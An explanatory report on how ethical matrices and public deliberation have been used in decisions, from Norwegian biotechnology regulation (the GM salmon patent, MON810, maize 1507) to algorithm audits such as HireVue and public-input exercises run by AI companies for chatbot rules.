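If a regulator or company used the ethical matrix and then decided differently, that would be good evidence that the matrix works. In 2004 the EU-funded project whose report Beekman edited looked for organisations that used the matrix or any of twelve other ethical frameworks.

### Who used an ethical framework in 2004

The researchers compiled 42 case studies covering ten British government bodies, five companies (AstraZeneca, Monsanto, Novo Nordisk, Novartis and Pfizer), five funding bodies, four campaign or consumer groups, and 18 other European organisations and programmes. The researchers read official documents and compared what the organisations claimed about ethics with the tools they named.

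Few organisations named any framework, and those that used one mostly relied on committees and codes of conduct. The Italian and Greek national bioethics committees, for example, had no formal framework for reaching a decision. An exception was the Dutch commission on genetic modification, whose five-step procedure included listing the values a research project would affect, listing the project's aims, and weighing the two lists against each other.

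The project also sent a questionnaire to people who work on biotechnology across Europe. Only 33 of the 88 replies contained a completed questionnaire. The response rate was about 15% for individuals and 18% for organisations. Many of the civil servants and researchers who left the form blank did not think their work involved ethical issues.

The researchers concluded that very few of the available frameworks were used in any formal process. Their data are thin, since they concentrated on Britain and Norway and heard from few people. But the data probably overstate how common ethical tools were, because people who use such tools are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. Mepham and Kaiser were among the researchers and had good reason to report any use of the matrix by regulators. The six users they listed do not license products: the Food Ethics Council, Norway's research ethics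 committee for science and technology, a German academy, the British research funder BBSRC, an association for animal production, and the campaign group Compassion in World Farming.

Beekman warns that some companies use ethical principles for public relations, while their real decisions "may look very different". The researchers could not tell how rigorously any organisation, public or private, applied the methods it described. They still thought the companies' claims were worth collecting, because those claims show what companies believe outsiders expect of them.

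### Fisheries and polluted land

Norway's research ethics committee began the fisheries exercise in 1999 with the Norwegian Fishermen's Association and the Research Council of Norway. Important decisions about long-term strategy were pending, and Kaiser and Forsberg say the aim was to prepare for an ethical debate about the fisheries of 2020. The organisers wrote future scenarios, used a matrix to evaluate different strategies, and held a "value workshop" for the interest groups.

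The fishermen's association was a partner, which should have improved the chances that someone would use the results, but there is no record of whether anyone did. Kaiser and Forsberg wrote about the method rather than the results for fisheries, and the manual by Mepham and colleagues reports no strategy that changed because of the workshop.

The British exercise on bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up pollution, has better evidence about the participants but no more about decisions. BBSRC commissioned it to learn what people thought of a technology whose development it might fund. Britain had perhaps 100,000 contaminated sites in 2002, and bioremediation was in use on fewer than 5% of them. The organisers held five focus groups:

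| Focus group | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Campaign groups | 5 |
| A national women's organisation | 7 |
| Technology specialists and regulators | 11 |
| General public, first group | 8 |
| General public, second group | 8 |

A final workshop had 12 participants. More than 85% of focus group members found the grid helpful, which is at least 34 people if all 39 answered. This is good evidence that they liked using it, but weaker evidence that the grid itself helped, because Mepham and colleagues report no comparison with groups that discussed the subject without it.

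The participants also reached conclusions that a research funder could have used. Most were very cautious about GM organisms and saw a need for them only for a few pollutants that persist in the environment. They thought researchers could do more with unmodified organisms and conventional plant breeding. Campaigners and members of the women's organisation worried that cheaper clean-up would encourage companies to keep polluting.

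BBSRC could have responded by funding work on unmodified organisms first, but Mepham and colleagues do not say what it did with the findings or report any funding decision that changed. They write that the matrix clarified the issues so that policymakers could have more confidence in their decisions. This describes a purpose, and they cite no policymaker who became more confident or decided differently.

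### The salmon patent

The GM salmon exercise was meant to support a particular decision. Norway created an ethics committee for patents when it adopted the EU's rules on patenting biotechnology. The Norwegian Patent Office has to consult this committee if it doubts whether the commercial use of an invention is compatible with "public order or morality". In August 2004 the office sent the committee a test case, an application to patent a fast-growing GM salmon that the office had held for several years. Kaiser's group then used the matrix to prepare material for the committee.

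A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it does not give anyone permission to farm the salmon. Refusing a patent would have made the salmon less profitable but not illegal.

*Patentnemnd uten portefølje* (2008), a report by the committee Den etiske nemnda for patentsaker on its own role, describes how the Patent Office asked it whether the modification made the fish suffer and whether any pollution damage had already occurred. On the first question, the committee applied a rule against patents on genetic changes that may cause animals to suffer without substantial medical benefit. It found a real risk to the fish and no such benefit.

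On the second, the committee accepted that no damage had occurred. But scientists had described plausible ways the modified fish could cause damage, wild salmon are very valuable to Norway, and by the time anyone had proof, it would be too late to repair the harm. The committee also compared the interests of the affected parties and decided that the gains for producers and consumers were too small to override the other concerns. It unanimously advised the Patent Office to refuse the patent.

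The applicant then sent more evidence, including a film of the salmon. The committee considered the evidence scientifically doubtful, partly because the documents were neither independent nor peer-reviewed, and stood by its advice. The Patent Office granted the patent anyway, but with narrower claims.

The matrix may have influenced the committee. A matrix encourages comparing the affected parties, and Ellen-Marie Forsberg, who had worked on the fisheries exercise, was a deputy member of the committee by 2008. But the committee's summary of its reasoning does not mention the matrix, and the Patent Office rejected the committee's main recommendation. The narrower claims might have been a response to the advice, but the committee could not tell because the Patent Office never shared its further reasoning.

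By 2008 the salmon was still the only case the committee had received, although the Patent Office handled about 600 biotechnology applications a year. The Patent Office said the arrangement worked "very satisfactorily" and that it had to consult the committee only when in doubt. The committee feared that it was serving mainly as an indulgence, the Church's old pardon for sins, with no real effect on decisions. Den etiske nemnda for patentsaker asked for written reasons whenever the Patent Office rejected its advice, and for the right to comment on cases without an invitation. Both would have helped, because even an adviser with a good method has little power if the decision-maker can choose not to consult it and can overrule it without explanation.

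Norway joined the European patent system in January 2008, which was likely to reduce the committee's role further. The European Patent Office would now grant most patents valid in Norway, and it did not have to consult the committee. The committee could still advise if someone later challenged a patent in Norway.

The legal test was also narrow. Forsberg, Hanssen and colleagues (2017), in *Patent Ethics*, used a matrix to compare public and professional concerns about biotechnology patents with those the patent system considers. They drew on documents and a survey of experts and interest groups connected with Norwegian fish farming, and found the system deals with only a small part of these concerns. A matrix can therefore raise many serious objections that a patent official has no legal power to act on.

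### A law that makes ethics part of approval

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 gives ethical objections much more legal force. The authorities may approve releasing a GM organism only if there is no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and is likely to promote sustainable development. The law's stated purpose includes ensuring that people use gene technology in an ethically justifiable way.

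In Norway, a scientific committee on food safety assesses the risks, and the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board assesses sustainability, social benefit and ethics. The Environment Agency combines their findings into a recommendation, and the government decides. Myskja and Myhr (2020), in *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms*, explain that social benefit means benefit within Norway, while the Board may consider effects abroad under sustainability and ethics.

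Like the patent committee, the Board only gives advice. Unlike in patent cases, the government has to consider the three criteria in every case where they apply, and failing any one of them can be enough for a refusal, according to the Board's review of the law, *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (Bioteknologirådet, 2026).

The criteria mainly let Norway veto products that the EU has already approved. Norway is outside the EU but must follow many of its rules as a member of the European Economic Area. Under the EU's directive on releasing GM organisms, an EU approval also applies in Norway unless Norway prohibits the product. The ethics test covers living organisms, including grain that could germinate, but not processed products such as oil or flour, which fall under Norwegian food law.

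### The case of maize MON810

MON810 is a GM maize that makes its own insecticide against pests such as the larvae of the European corn borer moth. It is the only GM crop grown in the EU, mostly in Spain. In *Responsible Innovation in GMO Governance*, Amelie Riedesel, then an undergraduate at Maastricht University, followed MON810's assessment in Norway.

The scientific committee concluded in 2013 that growing MON810 was unlikely to harm the environment in Norway. The Advisory Board reached a negative conclusion on sustainability and social benefit. The corn borer hardly occurs in Norway, so farmers there did not need the maize's protection against it. Farmers and others in the supply chain would have to pay to keep MON810 separate from ordinary maize. The Board also worried that the insects could become resistant to the insecticide.

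The scientific committee had also recognised the uncertainty about resistance but did not treat it as a reason to expect harm. As in the dispute over bST, different bodies looked at similar evidence and disagreed about how much to worry.

The Environment Agency agreed with the Board and advised the government not to authorise cultivation. Riedesel documents no final decision by the ministry. MON810 is not among the ten plants that Myskja and Myhr list as prohibited in Norway. In 2026, Bioteknologirådet wrote that the only GM products approved for sale under the Act were six carnations. The case therefore seems to have stalled without a ban or an approval.

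The criteria appear to have changed the agency's advice, because the risk assessment alone gave no reason to refuse. But MON810 was an easy case. Riedesel cites earlier research suggesting that the lack of economic benefit explains the result better than cultural or ethical concerns do. A crop that helped Norwegian farmers but raised serious ethical objections would have been a much harder test.

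### Refusals on ethical grounds

The ten prohibited plants show how rarely the ethics test made the difference by itself:

| Plant | Year of ban | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chicory, maize Bt176 and two kinds of oilseed rape | 1997 | Resistance to antibiotics could spread to harmful bacteria |
| Oilseed rape Topas 19/2 | 2012 | Resistance to antibiotics could spread to harmful bacteria |
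| Oilseed rape GT73 | 2012 | The plant or its added gene could spread in the wild |
| Oilseed rape Ms8, Rf3 and a cross between them | 2017 | The plant or its added gene could spread in the wild |
| Maize 1507 | 2017 | Ethics, because the maize tolerates a weedkiller that Norway prohibits |

The reasons for all ten bans also include a lack of social benefit and the availability of alternatives. But in nine cases Norway also cited a risk to health or the environment, which might have been enough to justify the ban. Myskja and Myhr reply that such risks are hard to separate from the wider criteria. Nobody could calculate how likely antibiotic resistance was to spread from a GM plant, so the authorities had to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable. Norway's strict policy on antibiotics affected that decision.

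Maize 1507 is the clearest example of ethics changing an outcome. It tolerates glufosinate-ammonium, a weedkiller that Norway prohibits because of its effects on health and the environment. The EU had approved imports of the maize, and its approval would have applied in Norway without the criteria. The Board argued that importing the maize would mean accepting risks for foreign farm workers that Norway would not accept for its own, and the government followed this advice and banned it. Bioteknologirådet confirms that the ban did not rest on any risk to health or the environment in Norway, and that this was the only time the criteria were the sole ground for a refusal.

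One objection is that Norway imports many ordinary crops that foreign farmers have treated with pesticides it doesn't allow. Myskja and Myhr answer that breeders created maize 1507 specifically for use with the prohibited weedkiller. That difference is real, but it would matter little to a farm worker who breathes in a prohibited pesticide while spraying an ordinary crop. The argument would be stronger if Norway applied it to all imports.

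The ban probably cost Norway very little. Norwegian fish farms need large amounts of feed, and from about 2008 four feed producers had permission to use processed material from 19 GM plants. They never used any, because they feared that customers would stop buying the salmon, and the exemption ended in 2014. The maize 1507 case therefore shows that a legal ethics test can stop a product, but not that a government would accept a large economic loss for ethical reasons.

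### Could officials apply the criteria?

Words like "sustainable" and "ethically justifiable" are too general to decide a case, so the Board began writing guidance. Parts of its first report, from 2000, became an appendix to the official rules on impact assessment in 2005. Later guides covered insect-resistant plants, weedkiller-tolerant plants and social benefit. They include practical questions, such as whether farmers can obtain seed and whether the crop will be profitable for growers both within five years and after more than 20.

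Most applicants did not answer Norway's questions about social benefit. Myskja and Myhr suggest two sensible commercial reasons: Norway is a small market, and a company that answers there implicitly accepts that other countries may ask too. A 2009 study of two applications for GM plants found useful information about health and environmental risks but little about sustainability or benefit to society.

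Only one applicant answered, a producer of GM carnations. It described its efforts to make production more sustainable and pointed to new flower colours, local jobs and better wages. The Board was unimpressed because the producer had not compared its carnations with unmodified ones. A majority still recommended approval, reasoning that the flowers were too unimportant to prohibit. Critics called this inconsistent with the Board's usual demand for a positive contribution, and some members later agreed that they should have voted against approval.

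The level of benefit required was also unclear. Many people in Norway thought a GM product had to be better than the existing alternatives, but the environment ministry said this was not the official interpretation.

In 2019 Forsberg, Kaiser and other scholars wrote guidance on the ethics criterion for the Environment Agency, and proposed that officials use a ready-made ethical matrix with a list of supporting questions. The Board wanted to simplify the matrix by removing four of its values (non-harm, stewardship, care and naturalness). Bioteknologirådet does not mention the proposal in its 2026 review, so it's unclear whether officials ever used the matrix.

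Critics call the criteria vague, subjective and open to abuse. The same crop might also fail one year and pass later. Myskja and Myhr give the example of a weedkiller-tolerant soybean whose long-term effects are unknown at first, but which is later found to reduce ploughing and soil erosion. Myskja and Myhr reply that safety assessments require judgement too, and that regulators have often banned pesticides they once allowed. They also argue that the ethical assessment is cheap, because it relies mainly on reasoning from available information and can take place alongside the risk assessment.

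Their reply deals well with the charge of subjectivity but less well with the missing evidence. Safety assessors can usually demand data from an applicant, and the Board often had to judge social benefit without any. (Myhr was a member of the Board when it reviewed the law in 2026, and voted to keep the criteria.)

Opinions on Norway's gene technology law tended to follow people's interests. *Public Consultation on Proposed Revisions to Norway’s Gene Technology Act* analyses 46 responses to a proposal from the Board to relax the law. Industry groups called the existing law strict and outdated, and organisations working with gene technology complained that the wider criteria made decisions unpredictable. Farming and environmental organisations mostly said the law worked well and was flexible. The law can be both flexible and unpredictable, because letting a regulator judge each case makes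 its decisions harder for applicants to predict.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

Norway has started to narrow the ethics test. Since 1 October 2025 the test no longer applies to field trials of GM organisms, and Norway has also dropped it for clinical trials of GM medicines. In March 2026 the Environment Agency approved a field trial of a GM potato that resists late blight, a serious plant disease. It was the first such approval in the 33 years since the Act. The timing suggests that the test had discouraged researchers, although a single approval cannot show how much.

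In June 2026, ten of the Board's 15 members recommended abolishing the criteria. They argued that EU risk assessments are already thorough, and that Norway's additional criteria have made approval unpredictable and held back research. They also objected that the criteria can in practice only count against a product. Norway may prohibit a product the EU has approved, but it cannot approve one the EU has prohibited, however well the product scores on sustainability. The Board found no case in which the criteria had counted in a product's favour.

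The other five members wanted to keep the criteria, which they see as a form of democratic control over gene technology and a way to protect Norway's vulnerable ecosystems, small farms and consumer trust. In an earlier consultation reply, Bioteknologirådet had unanimously supported keeping ethics, sustainability and social benefit in the law as a single criterion.

All 15 members agreed that if the criteria stay, they need clearer definitions and more realistic demands for evidence. Nine wanted to merge the criteria into a single assessment, which would let a large social benefit make up for a modest ethical concern. The other six preferred separate assessments, which make it harder for one consideration to hide the others, but they still wanted officials to weigh the results together at the end. The ethical matrix has the same problem of weighing, but here someone has to issue a legal decision.

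The EU is preparing a regulation that would exempt some gene-edited plants from its rules on GM organisms, provided the genetic changes are small and stay within the plant's own species or species it can cross with. Bioteknologirådet expects that Norway would very probably have to exempt these plants too, and they would then no longer be subject to the ethics test.

The Norwegian government also wants to adopt the EU's 2003 regulation on GM food and animal feed. About 100 EU-approved products could then be sold in Norway without separate Norwegian approval. Most Board members think Norway would keep enough control, because a 2015 EU directive lets countries ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety. But the directive does not allow import bans, so unless Norway negotiated an exception, it could not repeat its ban on maize 1507, the only refusal based solely on the ethics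 test.

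## Grids and public panels already tried on AI

Norway's ethics test could stop a product, but the grids and public panels tried on AI had no legal force. Consultants, academics and AI companies ran them, and the companies were free to ignore the results. Most of the grids were for software that makes decisions about individuals, such as whom to interview for a job, while the public panels mostly discussed chatbots.

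### Concerns in place of principles

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil and the philosopher Hanna Gunn adapted Mepham's matrix for algorithms in *Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix* (2020). They kept a row for each affected group but replaced the three principles with concerns about the particular algorithm. One column might cover people the algorithm wrongly flags (false positives), and another might cover people it wrongly misses (false negatives).

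*Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), written for a US Senate forum on AI, sets out three steps for auditing an algorithm. The auditor first specifies a use case, meaning who uses the algorithm, on whom, and to make what decision. The auditor then asks each group how it thinks the system could fail or succeed, and takes the concerns from the answers. Finally, the auditor measures the concerns where possible and decides which most urgently need a response.

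DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix*, a report on one of O'Neil's talks, explains that the cells are coloured green for a positive effect, amber for a neutral one and red for a negative one. But O'Neil also uses red to indicate severity, saying of one red cell that "there is likely a major problem here, maybe a civil rights violation". So the colour combines scoring with some weighing, which Mepham keeps separate. This is a practical way to decide what to fix first, but a reader who sees only the colours can't tell whether two people disagree about the size of a harm or about how much it matters.

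Concerns are easier to measure than principles. An engineer can count false positives but would struggle to count infringements of autonomy. However, the columns now depend on whom the auditor asks. Job applicants might complain about inaccurate scores without anyone asking whether an employer should let software reject people at all. Mepham's autonomy column would at least raise that question. The philosopher Clinton Castro has since proposed a two-level version of the matrix in *The bi-level ethical matrix and near-term AI* (2025).

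### Two grids for one court algorithm

O'Neil's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool from the American company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested within two years. Judges can use the scores in sentencing. The news organisation ProPublica analysed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, while white defendants were twice as likely as Black defendants to be wrongly rated low risk.

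O'Neil drew a grid of ProPublica's argument, with rows for the court system, Black defendants and white defendants. The cell for Black defendants and false positives was red. Northpointe replied that its tool was fair by a different standard, predictive parity, which requires a high-risk rating to be equally reliable for each group. O'Neil drew a second grid for that argument.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Here are some invented figures for two groups of 100 defendants:

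| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrested within two years | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and rearrested | 35 | 14 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were correct | 70% | 70% |
| Share of people not rearrested whom the tool rated high risk | 30% (15 of 50) | 7.5% (6 of 80) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, so the tool passes Northpointe's test. But it fails ProPublica's, because a person in group A who would not have been rearrested is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as their counterpart in the other group. This happens because group A has a higher rearrest rate. When rates differ, designers generally cannot satisfy both standards unless the tool predicts perfectly.

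As with bST, the completed grid supports two verdicts, but here more data would not narrow the disagreement. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more in a courtroom. Neither standard deals with the problem that arrests are a poor measure of crime. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the first row of the table already reflects that.

O'Neil also discusses an algorithm that helped staff on a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania decide which families a social worker should visit. A false positive can lead to a child being taken from a safe home, and a false negative can leave a child in an abusive one. (DataIQ reverses the two labels by mistake.) O'Neil argues that anyone who uses the algorithm has chosen a balance between these errors and that it's better to admit it, though she doesn't claim to know the right balance.

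### The audit of HireVue

O'Neil's consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), uses the matrix commercially. Its audit of the hiring software company HireVue is the best evidence on whether a matrix can change a deployed AI system. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, screening candidates for their first jobs after college. Candidates recorded answers to interview questions and played psychometric games. Algorithms then scored the candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

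In April and May 2020, ORCAA interviewed HireVue's teams, organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, one of HireVue's clients, and a researcher on AI fairness. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, later said that ORCAA had also interviewed job candidates, but ORCAA's report lists only organisations that represent them.

ORCAA and HireVue then put the groups and their concerns on a grid and discussed which were most pressing. They looked for concerns that would stop the algorithm from working or be a "dealbreaker" for one of the groups. This avoids the problem of adding up scores, because a dealbreaker for disabled candidates stays on the list however much employers gain. But HireVue helped set the priorities without the candidates taking part.

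Four areas of concern came out of this: biased scores, assessments that did not suit everyone, candidates who opted out, and candidates who did not understand what the software was looking for. The report lists 20 steps for dealing with them:

| Status when ORCAA reported | Number of steps | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Done or begun before the audit | 6 | Phasing out the analysis of candidates' faces |
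| Completed since the audit | 4 | Changing how the software handles very short answers |
| In progress | 5 | Studying whether accents affect scores |
| Planned | 5 | Surveying job seekers about their willingness to take such tests |

The audit most clearly influenced a decision when HireVue changed how it scored short answers. HireVue had set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave answers like "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap.

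The audit led HireVue to change a product already in use, but whether the change helped anyone is less clear. Equal rates of human review are a kind of fairness, but a nervous candidate who says "I don't know" might do better with a human reviewer than with an algorithm. ORCAA does not report whether more minority candidates went on to interviews, and it relied on HireVue's own account of which steps were complete.

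HireVue's decision to stop analysing faces got more attention than any other change, but the audit deserves little credit for it. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reports that a privacy group had filed a complaint against HireVue with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and that the company acted partly because of such criticism. HireVue also lost little by stopping, since nonverbal data, according to Zuloaga, usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and about 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said the analysis was not worth the concern it caused.

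HireVue did have its own approval condition. It would not release an assessment if the gap in pass rates between groups was both statistically significant and large by the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines. Under that rule, a group may be suffering discrimination if its pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, which meets the rule. But HireVue's condition predated the audit and came from employment law, so it was not a result of the matrix either.

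In January 2021, HireVue issued a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that several publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting a narrow audit, and that the co-founder of another AI monitoring company said using the analysis as marketing undermined the whole field. HireVue replied that it had published the full report, that the press release had stated the audit's scope, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use.

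That reply is fair but incomplete, and HireVue was more open than most companies. The Markup found that audit reports are almost always covered by nondisclosure agreements. O'Neil said she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem that the company can't fix and could no longer plausibly deny knowing about. If so, the companies that agree to an audit are probably those that expect to do well, and ORCAA's clients are a poor guide to how the matrix would work on a reluctant company.

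O'Neil thinks auditing should continue after launch. She compares a deployed AI system to an aeroplane, which needs a cockpit as well as an inspection before take-off. Each concern in the matrix becomes a dial in that cockpit, with a limit that should trigger action. ORCAA now offers audits of generative AI with the same matrix. It still audits one specific use at a time, and a general-purpose chatbot has a huge number of uses, so an auditor would have to choose which to examine.

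### Grids for systems still on the drawing board

*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) uses the matrix earlier in development and stays closer to Mepham's layout. Its grid for a French music streaming service has columns for five values (culture, equity, diversity, trust and usefulness) and rows for listeners, artists, the service and independent record labels. For example, artists should have the same chance of being recommended whether or not they are already popular.

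The service's software recommends music that differs somewhat, but not too much, from what a listener already likes. A fan of trip hop might get dub or acid house, but not classical music. This fits the grid well, though the idea may not have come from the grid. Muhlenbach cites a French patent from June 2017, three years before his paper, and the company's original purpose was to promote independent music.

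In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) tried to make the matrix more systematic. Their method starts from five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system. Representation bias, for instance, comes from training data that leaves out part of the population, and deployment bias comes from using a system for something its designers did not intend. The biases are the columns, the affected groups are the rows, and each cell lists the harms people expect.

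They tested it on two uses of AI, hiring and diagnosing disease. For each combination of use, bias and affected group, ChatGPT-4 wrote a short scenario in plain language that addressed the reader as "you". After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students, mostly in computer science, at two European universities each read two scenarios and picked up to two harms per scenario from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. A harm went into the cell if at least half of the respondents chose it. If no harm reached half, the most popular one went in.

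The students most often expected patients to have worse health. The share who did ranged from 47% under deployment bias to 80% for a model too simple to fit its data. They mostly expected job applicants to lose opportunities. They expected groups of patients to be stereotyped, and 79% chose this harm when the system relied on a poor stand-in for what it was supposed to measure.

These results are unsurprising, since a hospital should already know that a faulty diagnostic tool could harm patients. ECHO would be more useful if it could identify which biases lead to which harms. Tantalaki and colleagues tested this for eight combinations of use and affected group, and counted a result as noteworthy if random variation would produce one like it less than 10% of the time. Five passed, but only the one for groups of patients would also have passed the more usual 5% threshold.

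They then looked within those five combinations for pairs of a bias and a harm that came up more often than expected, and found 23 out of 205. With their threshold, about ten pairs would stand out by chance alone. Some of the 23 also involve very few people. One links unrepresentative data in hiring to "technology-facilitated violence" against the software's developer. Each scenario had only about 16 answers, so the 12% of respondents who chose this pair were about two students.

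Tantalaki and colleagues rightly call this part of their analysis exploratory. The students were also guessing about other people's lives, and the list they answered from left out harms to society as a whole, such as greater inequality. No developer used the grids to build or withdraw anything. Among the AI matrices, only the HireVue audit is tied to a change in a deployed system, and that change was to a detail of how the product worked.

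### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies have run the larger exercises in public input. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff had written the list until then.

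*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 American adults used an online platform called Polis to vote on each other's proposed rules and add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Participants could not question experts or discuss the statements together, as they would at a consensus conference. The researchers kept the statements with enough support, merged duplicates and reworded what remained into principles a model could be trained on.

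About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on balanced and objective answers and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social categories in a standard test, including race, age and disability.

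This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public's rules caused the improvement. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had checked whether models trained this way follow any specific principle in their constitution. It found that models were good at obeying principles about what to avoid but worse at following principles about what to do. That matters here because the public tended to write principles about what to do.

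*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the project as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it amounts to a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose will govern everyone. The researchers had partly anticipated this problem. Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and they favoured statements that were popular in every group, not just overall. This protects only minorities large enough to form their own group. The method also excludes the most divisive questions. For example, the public constitution could not settle whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, because participants were split.

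The model based on the public's input was a research project, and Anthropic did not release it as a product. The company said when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024 that it had added a principle from this work to Claude's constitution, which was that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most consensus conferences can't be linked to a change in a product used by millions of people, though this was only one principle in a long list and hardly anyone would oppose it.

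### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 each for outside teams to design and test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The teams' methods included video discussions, online voting and AI-assisted deliberation. OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments were not meant to be binding, at least for now. In January 2024 it announced that it was forming a team to build public input into its own work.

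Since then, public input has gone mainly into the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour along with proposed rules. A larger effort, OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, followed in August 2025. About 1,000 more people, living in 19 countries, judged how models should respond to requests on subjects where people's values differ. All of them could read English, which most of the world's population cannot.

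OpenAI then compared their preferences with the Model Spec. It used one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade from 1 to 5 how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec, and measured agreement only where the grade was 5. It concluded that the participants largely agreed with the Spec. That may well be true, but the test of OpenAI's rules relied partly on grades from OpenAI's own model. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with a different grader.

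OpenAI sorted the disagreements into changes it would make to the Spec and changes it would not make for now because of what it called practical challenges. This is better practice than that of the French government, which never explicitly answered its 1998 citizens' panel. The public can see that OpenAI turned some requests down and can judge its reasons. The changes are also more likely to have resulted from the exercise than most of the French ones, because OpenAI identified them by looking for places where the participants and the existing document differed.

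The participants, however, gave their preferences individually. Unlike members of a lay panel, they didn't have to hear experts or persuade strangers. The exercise is closer to a detailed opinion survey than to a consensus conference, so it gives little idea of what people would accept after a weekend of debate.

### Meta's forums

Meta has come closest to the food and farming model by having people deliberate. It hired Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run deliberative polls, like the 1994 British poll on crime. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions.

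According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, 1,545 people took part in Meta's forum on generative AI. They came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues published the results in April 2024 in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The results were fairly favourable to the company. Most participants in each country thought AI had a positive impact. Most also thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to behave like humans, as long as users knew about it.

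"As long as users know" is a condition, much like the British panel's demand for labels on GM food. Meta could have met it with a notice or a setting. But the results only record opinions, so they can't show what Meta did with them or whether it would have built the chatbots differently without them.

In November 2025 Stanford held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or making purchases on a user's behalf. Meta, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part, and CIP advised them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a sample of 503 people in India and the United States. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants supported using agents for low-risk tasks but were more cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those if the agent protected their privacy and asked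 for approval before completing an action.

A product team could use this sort of advice because it specifies a safeguard and where it is needed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* had described the aim as letting the public weigh in on policy and product development decisions. But with six companies involved, it is hard to hold any one of them to the result, and none had promised beforehand to follow the participants' recommendations.

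CIP also runs its own "Global Dialogues", and it designed one round, on how far people trust AI agents, with the forum. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Participants wanted transparency, explanations and some way to challenge an automated decision. Since no AI company sets the questions alone, the dialogues are a useful check on the companies' own exercises. But they have the same trouble influencing companies, and a company has even less reason to respond to a dialogue it did not commission.

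### Behaviour, not release

The exercises differ in method but not much in the kind of question they put to the public:

| Exercise | Participants | Question | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | About 1,000 in the US | What rules should a chatbot follow? | Added a principle on disability to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten funded teams and their participants | How could the public help decide the rules for AI? | Set up a team to work on public input |
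| Meta and Stanford, results in 2024 | 1,545 in four countries | How should chatbots behave? | No specific change traced to the forum |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Which answers should models give on sensitive subjects? | Adopted some changes to the Model Spec and declined others |
| Six companies and Stanford, 2025 | 503 in India and the US | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? | No specific change traced to the forum |

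Participants in all these exercises considered how a chatbot or agent should behave, on the assumption that it would exist. This makes the exercises "technology-induced", like the German one on weedkiller-tolerant crops. None was about whether to release a model, and participants were never shown the evidence from a model's safety tests and asked whether the company should launch, delay or restrict it.

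In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP wrote that "deployment is happening right now, and decisions are de facto being made". CIP gave this as a reason to consult the public quickly, and it is a good one. But it also means that participants in the forum on agents were discussing products that companies had already begun to sell.

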